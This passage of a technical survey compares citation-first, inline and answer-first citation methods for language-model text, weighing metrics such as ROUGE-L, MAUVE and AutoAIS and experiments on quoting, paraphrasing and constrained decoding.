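| Questions | ROUGE-L | 37.2 ± 3.2 | 34.4 ± 2.7 | 38.2 ± 2.7 |
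| Questions | METEOR | 45.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
| Questions | BERTScore | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 0.6 |
| Questions | BLEURT | 60.5 ± 1.7 | 56.8 ± 1.7 | 58.5 ± 1.8 |
| Questions | MAUVE | 81.5 | 90.6 | 96.7 |

Attribute First has the highest ROUGE-L, METEOR and MAUVE on both tasks, and the uncited text has the highest BLEURT on both. Inline citation comes last on most measures, but it scores higher than the uncited text on MAUVE in both tasks and, very narrowly, on ROUGE-L for summaries. At face value, choosing sources first did no general harm to the text, and whether it helped depends on the measure.

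### Which differences could be chance

On summaries, Attribute First scores 1.9 ROUGE-L points higher than the uncited text. The two averages have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6, so if they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.6²), or 0.92. The difference is about 2.1 times that error. When two systems are equal, a difference more than twice its standard error occurs in about one in 20 comparisons.

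The next table gives each gap in points, with its ratio to the standard error in brackets.

| Task | Measure | Attribute First minus uncited | Attribute First minus inline | Inline minus uncited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | +1.9 (2.1) | +1.7 (1.8) | +0.2 (0.2) |
| Summaries | BERTScore | +0.2 (0.7) | +0.5 (1.8) | −0.3 (1.1) |
| Summaries | BLEURT | −1.9 (1.7) | +2.9 (2.4) | −4.8 (4.5) |
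| Questions | ROUGE-L | +1.0 (0.2) | +3.8 (1.0) | −2.8 (0.7) |
| Questions | BERTScore | −0.1 (0.1) | +0.5 (0.6) | −0.6 (0.8) |
| Questions | BLEURT | −2.0 (0.8) | +1.7 (0.7) | −3.7 (1.5) |

Even if all three systems were equal, chance would probably produce about one ratio above 2 in 18 comparisons. Only inline citation's loss of 4.8 BLEURT points on summaries is clearly beyond chance. The two gaps between Attribute First and uncited summaries are borderline and point in opposite directions. On questions, no gap is distinguishable from zero.

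A paired test would be more sensitive because all three systems summarized the same sets of articles, and some sets probably lower every system's score. Subtracting one system's score from another's on each set removes this shared variation. The standard error of the difference is then √(a² + b² − 2rab), where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Hirsch and colleagues report neither r nor a paired test. If r were 0.5, the ratios for summaries would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 for ROUGE-L and from 1.7 to 2.3 for BLEURT. Both gaps could then be real, with Attribute First closer to the reference in wording and the uncited text closer as measured by BLEURT.

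Pairing would help less on the questions, where even a correlation of 0.9 would give a ROUGE-L ratio of only 0.7. Without pairing, the 95% interval for the ROUGE-L gap runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9, so a substantial loss remains possible. At this level of noise, detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,000 questions, or about 1,600 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5.

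The ranking of the systems also depends on the experiment. In 2024, inline citation scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L than this variant of Attribute First on the same sets of articles.

### What the citations supported

A reader might accept slightly worse prose in return for better citations, so Hirsch and colleagues also measured how well the citations supported the text. To simulate readers' highlights, they had GPT-4o split each sentence into short facts, 2.6 on average, and sampled ten facts per text. They then used the TRUE classifier to check whether the cited text supported each fact.

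They also added a search step to each generator. In the better of two versions, GPT-4o reads one fact and copies the source spans that support it. This is answer-first generation when the text has no citations. If the text already has citations, the search covers only the cited passages.

In the tables, "as written" means the fact in the text's own words, and "standalone" means a version that makes sense without the surrounding text. "Words cited" leaves out common words such as "the".

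| Summaries | AutoAIS, as written | AutoAIS, standalone | Human AIS, standalone | Words cited | Facts without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations, checked against all documents | 82.2 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 1,681.6 | 0.0% |
| No citations, then search | 62.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 0.0% |
| Inline citation | 67.4 | 74.8 | – | 979.1 | 5.2% |
| Inline citation, then search | 55.8 | 44.3 | – | 41.6 | 5.2% |
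| Attribute First | 80.3 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 33.0 | 0.4% |
| Attribute First, then search | 71.5 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 | 0.4% |

| Questions | AutoAIS, as written | AutoAIS, standalone | Human AIS, standalone | Words cited | Facts without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations, checked against all documents | 69.5 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 4,636.8 | 0.0% |
| No citations, then search | 65.1 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 38.1 | 0.0% |
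| Inline citation | 50.8 | 55.6 | – | 2,346.0 | 13.8% |
| Inline citation, then search | 56.8 | 52.8 | – | 42.0 | 13.8% |
| Attribute First | 88.0 | 83.9 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 0.0% |
| Attribute First, then search | 83.0 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 17.3 | 0.0% |

The system that doesn't cite scores well in the first row of each table because the classifier checked each of its facts against all the source documents. The result shows how well the text agrees with the documents as a whole, rather than the quality of its citations. A reader who wanted to verify one fact about a news story would still have to search every article. The table lists 0.0% of facts without citation because the calculation counts the entire collection as every fact's citation.

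It is fairer to compare Attribute First with the uncited text once a search has added citations, because their citations are about equally long. Attribute First has the higher classifier scores on both tasks. People also found more support in its citations for summaries (54.3% against 39.0%). They found less for questions (53.6% against 59.5%), but the standard errors are 8.6 and 7.7 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

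The other version of the search matches the internal representations of tokens in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It did much worse, with at most 46.6% of facts supported as written. Searching within Attribute First's citations cut their length by more than half but also removed evidence that some facts needed.

### What happens when pronouns get their names back

Decontextualizing a fact means rewriting it so that it makes sense without the rest of the text. In the answer about food labels, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. In a summary about a US Supreme Court nominee, "his views on presidential power" becomes "Brett Kavanaugh's views on presidential power".

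LAQuer requires the cited spans to support this fuller meaning. If o₁, …, oₙ are the highlighted pieces of a text o, and s₁, …, sₘ are the source spans, the condition is

concat(s₁, …, sₘ) ⊨ I(o₁, …, oₙ | o).

The left side joins the spans together, I stands for what the highlighted words mean in the whole text, and ⊨ means "entails".

The Tarn Bridge example shows how a short span can fail this test. Suppose Attribute First writes "Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge. It opened in May 1931." and cites the span "opened to traffic in May 1931" for the second sentence. The span supports "It opened in May 1931" as written, but it doesn't support "The Tarn Bridge opened in May 1931" because it doesn't name the bridge. The missing words come just before the span in passage A, so a citation to the full sentence would pass.

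On summaries, resolving such references lowered Attribute First's AutoAIS score from 80.3 to 58.0. Inline citation's score rose from 67.4 to 74.8, presumably because whole articles contain the names and a standalone fact is easier to match to them. On questions, Attribute First lost only 4.1 points. Its answers in the 2024 test were seldom longer than three sentences, so a pronoun was less likely to refer to something far back.

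Hirsch and colleagues think the loss of support arises because Attribute First doesn't decontextualize its citations. One remedy would be to resolve references before choosing the spans. Their search step attempts something similar by adding the citation from the earlier sentence that contains the name. Neither change has to alter the prose, so the loss of support doesn't show that the text itself is worse.

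On questions, the classifier scored Attribute First above uncited answers checked against all the documents, but human raters scored it well below them. The classifier accepted 83.9% of Attribute First's standalone facts, while the raters accepted only 53.6%. This 30-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain it. For the uncited answers, the classifier's figure was 71.0% and the raters' was 90.9%.

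The length of the sources may explain part of this. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same 45 questions but replaced the TRUE classifier with GPT-4o because TRUE can only process a limited amount of text. A classifier that can't properly process 4,600 content words will miss support that a person would find. Length doesn't explain why TRUE accepted so many short spans that people rejected. Slobodkin and colleagues had found only moderate agreement between TRUE and human judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

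The human figures are also weak evidence. Hirsch and colleagues did the rating themselves, on 20 examples for each combination of system and task. In the 2024 test, outside raters accepted 94.4% of Attribute First's answer sentences, but they weren't judging standalone facts. The lower figure from Hirsch and colleagues probably reflects their stricter test more than worse citations.

### What similarity to a reference shows about prose

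Hirsch and colleagues measured text quality to check that methods with precise citations don't make the output less relevant. Of their five measures, they present only MAUVE as a measure of fluency. Slobodkin and colleagues had earlier relied on human raters to judge fluency because they thought no reliable automatic measure existed.

ROUGE-L can score bad prose above good prose. Against the reference "Ada Kessler designed the bridge, which opened in 1931", the garbled "Ada Kessler designed the bridge, which in opened 1931" scores 0.89, while the fluent rewording that begins with the bridge scores 0.48.

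ROUGE-L can also reward copying. If the reference repeats passage A's "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931", a system that copies the same words scores 1. A system that writes "Cars first crossed the Tarn Bridge in May 1931" scores 0.67, although its sentence is just as clear. Attribute First starts from copied spans, so it could score higher simply by keeping source wording that also appears in the reference.

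This is plausible for the questions, because the references are cited answers that raters had judged fully supported, and such text probably stays close to its sources. It also fits the results on summaries, where Attribute First scored higher on shared words but lower on BLEURT. But a system that selected better content could produce the same pattern. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how much wording each text shares with its sources, which would help separate the two explanations. Experiments that vary closeness to the source's wording are a better test.

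However, building sentences from selected source text doesn't always raise ROUGE-L. In GenerationPrograms, a model first writes a short program for each sentence of its answer. The program lists source sentences and specifies whether to paraphrase, shorten or merge them, with instructions such as "focus on the starting point of the river". Separate model calls then carry out these operations, and the listed sentences become the citation. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare this method with inline citation to source sentences, on the questions from the LAQuer test.

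| Measure | Inline citation | GenerationPrograms |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Correctness out of 100, judged by a language model | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Same information as the reference, judged by people (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Fluency, judged by a language model (1 to 3) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Coherence, judged by a language model (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The language model rated the two systems almost equally correct, although one scored 7.6 points lower on ROUGE-L. Two people who rated 25 pairs of answers preferred the lower-scoring system (p = 0.03). With so few answers, the preference needs confirmation, but it shows that a system with a lower ROUGE-L score can be better even in content.

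Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to style and length. The inline prompt contains finished answers for the model to imitate, while the GenerationPrograms prompt contains programs. GenerationPrograms also produces longer answers. Differences in prompts may matter in the LAQuer test too. In the 2024 test, Attribute First's prompt for summaries had three worked examples and the uncited system's had one. Hirsch and colleagues reused Attribute First's prompt and examples, so some of its similarity to the references could come from having more of them in its prompt.

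The gap also varies with the model and the citation format. With Llama 3.3 70B, GenerationPrograms trailed inline citation by 7.7 points when both cited sentences but by only 0.8 when both cited documents. GenerationPrograms' answers were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from the inline system, which scored 32.5 when citing sentences and 25.6 when citing documents.

Wan and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. A model first copied the relevant sentences from each document, and the writing system received only those sentences. The table gives ROUGE-L for GPT-4o with sentence citations.

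| Writing system | Questions, full text | Questions, selected sentences | Summaries, full text | Summaries, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | 39.9 | 43.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| GenerationPrograms | 32.3 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 17.8 |

Selecting first raised ROUGE-L on questions and lowered it on summaries for both systems. If the standard errors are similar to those in LAQuer, inline citation's gain of 3.3 points on questions could be chance, but its loss of 4 points on summaries probably isn't. One likely reason is that a question specifies what the model should select, while a summary needs broad coverage that a selection can easily miss. Such a loss of content needn't make the sentences less fluent. Attribute First keeps the text around its selected spans in the prompt, so it should lose less content.

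### How well the scores track human judgment

Older research on summarization found similar problems. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 13 systems on 100 articles and found weak correlations, and even weaker ones with more reference summaries. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured how often automatic scores rank two systems in the same order as people do. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the score had almost no relation to the human ranking. BERTScore also did much worse on close pairs than on all pairs.

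Attribute First's 1.9-point lead on summaries is larger than that, but still small compared with the roughly 5 points that Deutsch and colleagues call a large gap. The number of documents matters too. In their data, rankings from two random samples of about 100 articles typically disagreed on 10% to 20% of system pairs. Hirsch and colleagues had only 65 sets of articles and 45 questions.

The human ratings behind these correlations were about content. Deutsch and colleagues used two datasets. In one, people rated a summary's relevance, and in the other they checked how much of the reference's content the summary contained. Even a perfect correlation with these ratings would therefore be weak evidence about fluency.

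BLEURT and BERTScore are less likely to give Attribute First credit for copying, but a fluent summary that reports other facts from the same articles should score lower on both. BLEURT was also trained on single sentences, so it is poorly suited to whole summaries. Inline citation's 4.8-point loss on summaries is therefore good evidence that the text changed, but not that it became harder to read.

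ROUGE-L can change a lot for reasons other than style. Yeginbergen and colleagues, who use it to measure whether answers are correct, asked small models to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote. On biomedical questions that call for a summary, the models' answers scored 38.7 with quotes and 27.0 without citations. On the same type of question from ExpertQA, the scores were 17.6 and 17.5. A change in fluency is unlikely to explain a gain of 11.7 points on one dataset and almost none on the other.

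### MAUVE on 65 summaries

Attribute First's largest lead is on MAUVE, where it scores 25 points above uncited text on summaries and 15 on questions. MAUVE is also the only one of the five measures that could be said to measure fluency. Pillutla and colleagues tested it on continuations of web text, where its scores matched people's judgments of which model sizes wrote better. In one case, people preferred a small model's text to a medium model's, and MAUVE also scored the small model higher, while the other automatic measures did not.

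But its estimates need far more text than Hirsch and colleagues had. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) recommends at least 1,000 texts in each set being compared and warns that smaller samples give higher and less stable scores. It also recommends texts of at least 256 tokens, because MAUVE may miss differences between shorter ones. Most of the answers to the 45 questions were probably shorter than that.

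The upward bias doesn't explain Attribute First's lead, since all three systems had the same number of texts. The bias may even make a real difference look smaller. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), reducing the number of texts from 1,024 to 128 raised every system's MAUVE score but shrank the gap between the best and worst systems from 0.62 to 0.36, on a scale of 0 to 1.

Random error is the greater worry. In *RankGen* (2022), five runs of one model with 7,713 texts each scored from 75.9 to 80.3 on the 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, it would be about 16 points with 65 texts. The standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores would then be about 23 points, nearly as large as Attribute First's lead on summaries. This estimate is rough because the models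 and texts differ and the scale has a ceiling. The three systems did rank in the same order on both tasks, which would happen by chance one time in six.

MAUVE sorts texts into clusters, and *SOL* (2026) shows that the MAUVE score also depends heavily on the number of clusters. The 84.9 for Attribute First in LAQuer therefore can't be compared with, for example, the 81.9 that the smaller FRONT model scored on ASQA.

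A high MAUVE score also doesn't necessarily mean the prose is fluent. According to *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), MAUVE can't separate the quality of a set of texts from its diversity. If a system that doesn't cite opened every summary with the same phrase, its score could fall even though each summary read well. *RankGen* also found that shorter texts score higher, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. On the questions, uncited answers scored lowest, but the reference answers came from systems that cite, so the scores may simply reflect that those systems' answers resemble one another.

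### Ratings of the prose itself

A survey by Schreieder and colleagues found that most direct measures of fluency rely on human or language-model judges. The equal scores for GenerationPrograms and inline citation come from a language model using G-Eval, a standard prompt for rating text. They are mildly reassuring, because GenerationPrograms writes each sentence without seeing the others, which might make the text disjointed. But 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 3 is a strangely low fluency score for text by GPT-4o, and scores that are nearly all at the bottom of the scale can't show much about differences between methods.

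The people in that experiment rated how well an answer matched the information in the reference, so their preference for GenerationPrograms doesn't measure fluency either.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) measured readability with scores on which higher numbers mean easier text. Cited answers written by people typically scored about 50, roughly high-school level, as did the documents they cited. Cited answers written by language models typically scored just above 20, a college level, although their sources were no harder. Raters could find such text fluent and still have to work to understand it. The study had no uncited machine answers for comparison, so it doesn't show that citing made the text harder.

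None of these later studies had people rate the fluency of citation-first text beside uncited text from the same model. The 2024 ratings didn't include that comparison either, and they left out the strict version of Attribute First, which writes one sentence at a time and can't revise its draft. If choosing sources first harms the prose, the harm is most likely to appear in that version.

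## Whether the cost comes from staying close to the source's wording

When a model picks its sources is a separate design choice from how closely its text follows their wording. Attribute First copies spans before writing but then restates them in new sentences, and FRONT does the same with its quotes. An answer-first model that drafts with the passages in view can copy whole sentences from them and have citations added later.

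| | Text copies the source | Text rewords the source |
|---|---|---|
| Sources first | The model picks quotes and joins them with a few words | The model picks quotes and writes new sentences from them |
| Answer first | The model copies from the passages as it drafts, and a search then finds the places | The model drafts freely, and a search then looks for support |

If cited text reads badly, the cause could be the order of citing and writing or copying the source's wording. LAQuer's quality scores can't separate these causes, because Attribute First's output may differ from uncited text in both ways.

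### An early test of grounding and fluency

In theory, grounding should harm fluency because a model that has to agree with a document has fewer sentences to choose from. In 2023, researchers tested this on Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each model wrote the next reply in 100 conversations from QReCC, a set of question-and-answer dialogues that includes the web page behind each answer.

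A reply counted as fluent if it made sense in the conversation, which is a loose measure because a clumsy reply can still make sense. People rated 400 replies, and the researchers wrote a prompt for PaLM to predict such ratings, with an error rate of about 4%. For attribution, they used an entailment classifier. Its output matched human AIS judgments in 75% of cases when it was given all the evidence at once, and in 87% when it compared the reply with two sentences of evidence at a time and the highest score was kept.

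When the prompt included the whole conversation, adding the right evidence greatly improved attribution, and the replies still made sense. Larger models did better on the two measures combined. Always choosing the most probable token instead of sampling helped about as much as moving up one model size.

The researchers fixed the length of the prompt, so adding evidence displaced some of the conversation, starting with the oldest turns. At the extreme, the prompt contained all the evidence but not even the user's question. As evidence replaced conversation, attribution rose but fewer replies made sense. From this simulation, they concluded that supplying three retrieved passages instead of one can often improve attribution but reduce fluency.

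Much of that loss probably came from the missing conversation rather than the evidence, since a model will have trouble replying sensibly without the question in its input. Context length is also less of a constraint now. PaLM could handle about 2,000 tokens, while Anthropic's current advice on quoting is for documents of more than 20,000 tokens.

The proposed remedy was to have a small model write several replies using different numbers of passages. Replies that made no sense were discarded, and the one with the best attribution score was kept. In a test with seven prompts per conversation, the smallest model with this selection did about as well as the largest without it. But the same automatic scores were used both to pick the replies and to grade them, so the test probably overstates the gain.

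These experiments varied the amount of evidence and the size of the model. They didn't measure how closely the replies followed the source's wording, so they can't show whether copying makes text less fluent. Later studies tested that more directly.

### Five distances from the source

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, kept the chosen quotes the same and changed how freely the text used them. They define five points on a scale. If Q stands for the quotes cited for a sentence u, the points are:

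- *Extractive*: a list of source snippets, like a page of search results.
- *Quoted*: word-for-word quotes in quotation marks, with as few linking words as possible.
- *Paraphrased*: u has the same meaning as Q in other words, so each entails the other (Q ⇔ u).
- *Entailed*: u may leave things out and draw conclusions, but it adds nothing that Q doesn't support (Q ⇒ u).
- *Abstractive*: u may also contain claims that no quote supports.

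The Tarn Bridge passages illustrate the middle three. Suppose a user asks when work began on the bridge that Ada Kessler designed. Passage B names the designer, and passage A gives the opening date and how long construction took.

| Version | Answer | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge" (B). It "opened to traffic in May 1931" (A). "Building it took four years" (A). | Whether the quotes mean the same in their original context |
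| Paraphrase | Ada Kessler, an engineer, drew up the plans for the Tarn Bridge (B). Construction lasted four years, and the first traffic crossed in May 1931 (A). | Whether each new phrase means the same as the original |
| Synthesis | Work on Ada Kessler's Tarn Bridge began in about 1927 (A, B). | Whether the two passages together lead to a date that neither contains |

The quotation is choppy and never answers the question, but a reader can find every quote with a text search. The paraphrase is smoother, but a search for "drew up the plans" finds nothing, so the reader has to locate the right line in the source and compare meanings.

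Only the synthesis gives the reader a date, and it takes ten words. To check it, the reader must open both passages, find three facts, subtract four years from 1931 and assume that the bridge opened soon after the builders finished. If the model had miscalculated and written 1925, the sentence would look just as convincing and carry the same citations.

### What raters thought of each version

To produce the versions, GPT-4 first answered each question with quotes from source snippets. Worledge and colleagues generated ten such answers per question and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in the kept answers were quotation. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer as a paraphrase, an entailed answer and an abstractive answer, without seeing the snippets again. A further step matched each new sentence to the original quotes. Every version therefore began with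 sources chosen in advance.

The researchers added two systems for comparison. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex software looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app as of August and September 2024, which may cite sources it didn't use for the answer.

The 480 questions came from four groups: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one paid raters scored fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. The support figures below are calculated from the researchers' counts over all sentences.

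| Version | Words per answer | Sentences with full support | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 90.3% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 88.7% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85.2% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76.2% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added | 34 | 43.5% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 16.8% | 1.00 |

Raters found the lists of snippets least fluent, the quoted answers much more fluent, and the three reworded versions most fluent. When a quoted answer did not get the top fluency rating, its paraphrase did in 91.4% of cases and its entailed version did in 98.5%.

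The quoted answers usually read badly where a quotation was joined to the surrounding text. One answer about a cancelled film said there would be no next movie "as 'Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day'". The paraphrase replaced this with an ordinary sentence saying that the film was never made.

This is good evidence that copying can make prose awkward and that choosing sources first doesn't have to. GPT-4 wrote clumsy text when it had to repeat the quotes and fluent text when it could reword the same quotes. Raters also found the entailed answers about as fluent as Gemini's. That is close to the comparison missing from the tests of Attribute First, although Gemini is a different model and a three-point scale can't separate good prose from very good prose.

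The experiment probably overstates how much quoting reduces fluency. Worledge and colleagues picked the quoted answer with the least connecting text out of ten, and that one is unlikely to be the most readable. The other versions also benefited from a second draft.

Usefulness also rose along the scale, with a reported increase of more than 200% from the snippets to GPT-4's answers from memory. An average of ratings from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the calculation presumably used rescaled ratings or the share of high ratings.

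The failures are easier to interpret. About a quarter of the quoted answers that Worledge and colleagues examined missed the top usefulness rating, for reasons that depended on the question:

- For medical advice, 80% of these weaker answers were too long.
- For third-graders, 72% used an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" in an answer about the Episcopal Church.
- For questions that combine facts, 52.5% gave the premises but not the conclusion.

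Paraphrasing can fix an unsuitable style, but by definition it can't shorten the content or draw a conclusion. So for medical questions and questions that combine facts, paraphrases were about as useful as quotations, and usefulness improved only with the entailed version.

### What happens to checking

Rewording made the citations only slightly less accurate. In every version built from chosen quotes, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences fell gradually from quotation to entailed text, then more sharply for the abstractive version, which was allowed to add unsupported claims.

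The kind of failure also changed. In the quoted answers, most sentences without full support had no citation, which a reader notices at once. In the entailed answers, two-thirds of such sentences had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, so a reader would have to open the source to find the problem.

Raters also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, though the meaning was supposed to be the same. For the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory, they took up to three times as long. The increase remained when Worledge and colleagues counted only fully supported sentences, so faulty citations don't explain it. Shorter answers didn't save time overall either. When every sentence had a citation, raters needed at least about as long to check a whole entailed answer as a quoted one, although the entailed answers were 42% shorter on average.

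Raters checked quotes quickly partly because the instructions told them to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to judge whether it was taken out of context. A reader without that assurance also has to compare the quotation with the source.

Copied words also don't help attribution much if the link to their source is lost. Besides the compressor that summarized its sources, Mody tested one that only deletes words. A model that answered from the shortened text had a citation precision of 0.53 against that text but only 0.10 against the original passages, close to the 0.12 for summaries. The remaining words all came from the sources, but the system didn't record which sentences they came from, and the automatic search often failed to trace them back. The search accepted only single snippets that supported a whole piece of shortened text, so it will have missed some real support.

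### Copied facts with free text between them

In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) proposed a semi-extractive format, which falls between quotation and free prose. The model copies the facts word for word, marks the source of each copied span and writes the text that connects them. For the bridge, a semi-extractive answer might be: "Ada Kessler" designed the Tarn Bridge, which "opened to traffic in May 1931". The quotation marks here stand for the source markings, which could also be a different color for each source. A copied span can be as short as a name or a date, which fits into a sentence more easily than a full clause.

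People with degrees in journalism or related fields wrote 4,009 semi-extractive answers to 1,376 questions. These examples make up QuoteSum, the dataset on which CoTAR's developers later tested GPT-4. Schuster and colleagues then had PaLM 2 answer questions with either semi-extractive examples in its prompt or ALCE's examples of reworded answers with inline citations.

The semi-extractive answers scored much higher on ROUGE-L (64.5 against 54.7), but human raters found them slightly less fluent. The raters scored 100 answers of each kind from 1 to 5. They rated the semi-extractive answers higher for how fully the sources supported them and for how much the citations helped with checking.

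The ROUGE-L lead has explanations other than better prose. The reference answers were semi-extractive, so a system that copied the same spans would match them. The semi-extractive prompt also took its examples from the QuoteSum questions most similar to each test question, while ALCE's prompt always used the same four examples. When Schuster and colleagues used the QuoteSum examples with ordinary sentence citations, the score was 60.2, which removed more than half of the 9.7-point lead.

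Raters needed less than half as much time per word for the semi-extractive answers. These answers were longer, so the time for fixed tasks such as reading the question was spread over more words, and the saving on a whole answer was probably smaller. The copied spans were also colored to match highlights in the sources, which may have helped raters as much as the exact wording did.

The same raters gave semi-extractive answers by human writers almost perfect fluency scores. So copying facts doesn't have to make prose awkward if the writer chooses spans that fit and connects them well. PaLM 2 was worse at this than the human writers in 2023. Newer models may now do it as well as people, but confirming that would require a new test with readers.

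### Forcing the quotes to be exact

A model that writes semi-extractive answers can still invent or alter text it marks as copied. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prevent this with Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), a method they present in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They developed it with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a reworded instruction may no longer comply with the approved manual.

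The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. Until it closes the quote, software restricts its choice of tokens, much as in ReClaim. If l(v) is the model's raw score for a token v, and F is the set of tokens that continue an exact match with one of the passages, the new score is

l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F or closes the quote, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ gives a token zero probability. ReClaim copies whole sentences, but CHyD lets a quote start and stop anywhere in a passage.

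The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. The model still determines when to quote, which span to copy and what to write in between. It could write that Ada Kessler designed "two dams in the north of the county" in "May 1931". Both quotes are exact, but the sentence is unsupported because May 1931 is when the bridge opened.

Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with the ordinary semi-extractive method, in which the model also puts its evidence in brackets but is not forced to copy it exactly. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters on four datasets. The table gives averages, with ROUGE-L and MAUVE scored from 0 to 1.

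| Model | Method | ROUGE-L | MAUVE | Exact quotes | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.681 | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | CHyD | 0.445 | 0.678 | 100.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | Ordinary | 0.435 | 0.678 | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | CHyD | 0.444 | 0.766 | 98.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 | Ordinary | 0.472 | 0.610 | 87.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 | CHyD | 0.461 | 0.589 | 100.0% | 2.9 |

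Without the constraint, between one in eight and more than one in three supposed quotes didn't appear word for word in the source. With it, few errors remained, mostly because the model sometimes produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, which the software didn't recognize as the start of a quote. The constraint roughly doubled the average time per answer. On the dataset with the longest passages, answers took about 6 seconds instead of about 2.

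### Whether readers would notice a loss

With Llama 3.1, the constraint changed ROUGE-L by only 0.002. Signé and colleagues conclude from such results that the loss of fluency is practically non-existent. The scores do rule out a severe loss. A small model that could only return a span of source text, with no sentence around it, had an average ROUGE-L of 0.238 and a MAUVE of 0.097, far below every system in the table.

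But the average combines gains and losses. Mistral's average rose because its ROUGE-L increased from 0.352 to 0.453 on one of the four datasets, which consists of medical multiple-choice questions where the source text is an answer option of about five tokens. On both of the datasets with reference answers longer than 60 tokens, where there is more prose to judge, all three models had small losses of between 0.006 and 0.034.

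ROUGE-L could also miss an awkward join. When an answer and its reference each have 64 words, one more shared word raises the score by 2/128, or about 0.016. A difference of 0.002 therefore equals one extra shared word in every eight answers. Every answer could contain a badly connected quote without changing the number of shared words.

ROUGE-L favored PaLM 2's semi-extractive answers by almost 10 points, but readers found them slightly less fluent. Answers could therefore lose fluency even when the ROUGE-L gap is near zero. Signé and colleagues had no human raters and recommend a human evaluation of fluency.

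Both methods in their comparison quote, and most of the ordinary method's quotes were already exact. The result therefore suggests that a system that already quotes can make its quotes exact with little harm to its prose. It doesn't show how either kind of answer compares with free prose, so it leaves open whether quoting itself harms prose.

How strictly a system enforces copying across the whole answer seems to matter more. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compares three ways of making answers copy heavily from their sources. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model. The version that encouraged copying without strictly requiring it had the best perplexity with two of the four models and the second-best with the other two. The two versions with strict rules were notably less fluent. Predictable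 text isn't always good text, but perplexity doesn't depend on a reference answer, so copying can't improve the score merely because the reference copied too. CHyD's rule is also strict, but it applies only inside the brackets and doesn't dictate how much the model quotes, which may be why its scores fell so little.

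## Which order gives more citations and more accurate ones

Published comparisons disagree about which order produces better citations. In a 2023 comparison, inline citation beat answer-first citation by a wide margin, but a 2025 comparison on four datasets recommended answer-first citation for high-stakes work. Much of the disagreement comes from differences other than order, such as whether the model had seen the sources when it wrote its draft. These comparisons mostly leave out citation-first generation.

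### Drafts written from memory

Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from the ALCE benchmark in two ways. For inline citation, they gave it the top five passages and told it to cite them. For answer-first citation, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a retriever then searched the top 100 passages for the best match to each statement. On QAMPARI, they measured correctness as the recall of list items.

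| Dataset | Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Inline | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ASQA | Answer-first | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | Inline | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| QAMPARI | Answer-first | 32.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | Inline | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ELI5 | Answer-first | 18.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The answers from memory had far worse citations, although on two of the three datasets they were more correct. Gao, Yen and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the inline system. The answers from memory were often true but didn't resemble any retrieved passage, so the search had little to match them with. The search also gave each statement exactly one citation, which is why recall and precision are equal and why a statement that needed two passages could never get full support.

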